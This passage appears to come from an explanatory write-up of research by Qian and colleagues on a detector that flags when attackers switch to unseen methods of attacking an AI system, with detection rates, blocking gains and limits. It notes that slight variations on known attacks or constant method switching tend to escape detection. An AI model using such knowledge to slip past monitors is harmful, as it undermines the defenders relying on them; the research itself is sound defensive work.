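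Testing prompts in batches also produces false alarms, because harmless traffic changes over time. A product launch in a new country or the start of the school year would change the distribution of prompts, and a test that compares new prompts only with last month's would flag the change. Someone would then have to look at the features and decide whether the change matters.

Qian and colleagues narrow the task to detecting when attackers switch to a previously unseen method. They fit a cluster to the examples of each known attack method. For each new prompt and each known method, they calculate p, the share of the method's examples that lie at least as far from the cluster's centre as the prompt does, and average −log p over the last ten prompts. If the prompts come from a known method, the average for that method is about 1. If only 5% of the method's examples lie at least as far out as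 each prompt, the average is about 3. The detector raises an alarm when the average is high for every known method three times in a row.

It detected 46% of the unseen methods and raised almost no false alarms when attackers only switched between known methods. A version that kept evidence from the whole history detected 65%. Adding the first version to MTK raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 40% to 47%, and adding the second raised it to 50%. Both results assume that a stricter review would stop every prompt sent to it.

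How well a new attack method could be detected depended almost entirely on how far it lay from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across eleven methods. A slight variation on a known attack would therefore tend to go unnoticed, as would an attacker who kept switching methods. The streams also contained only attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate those from other prompts.
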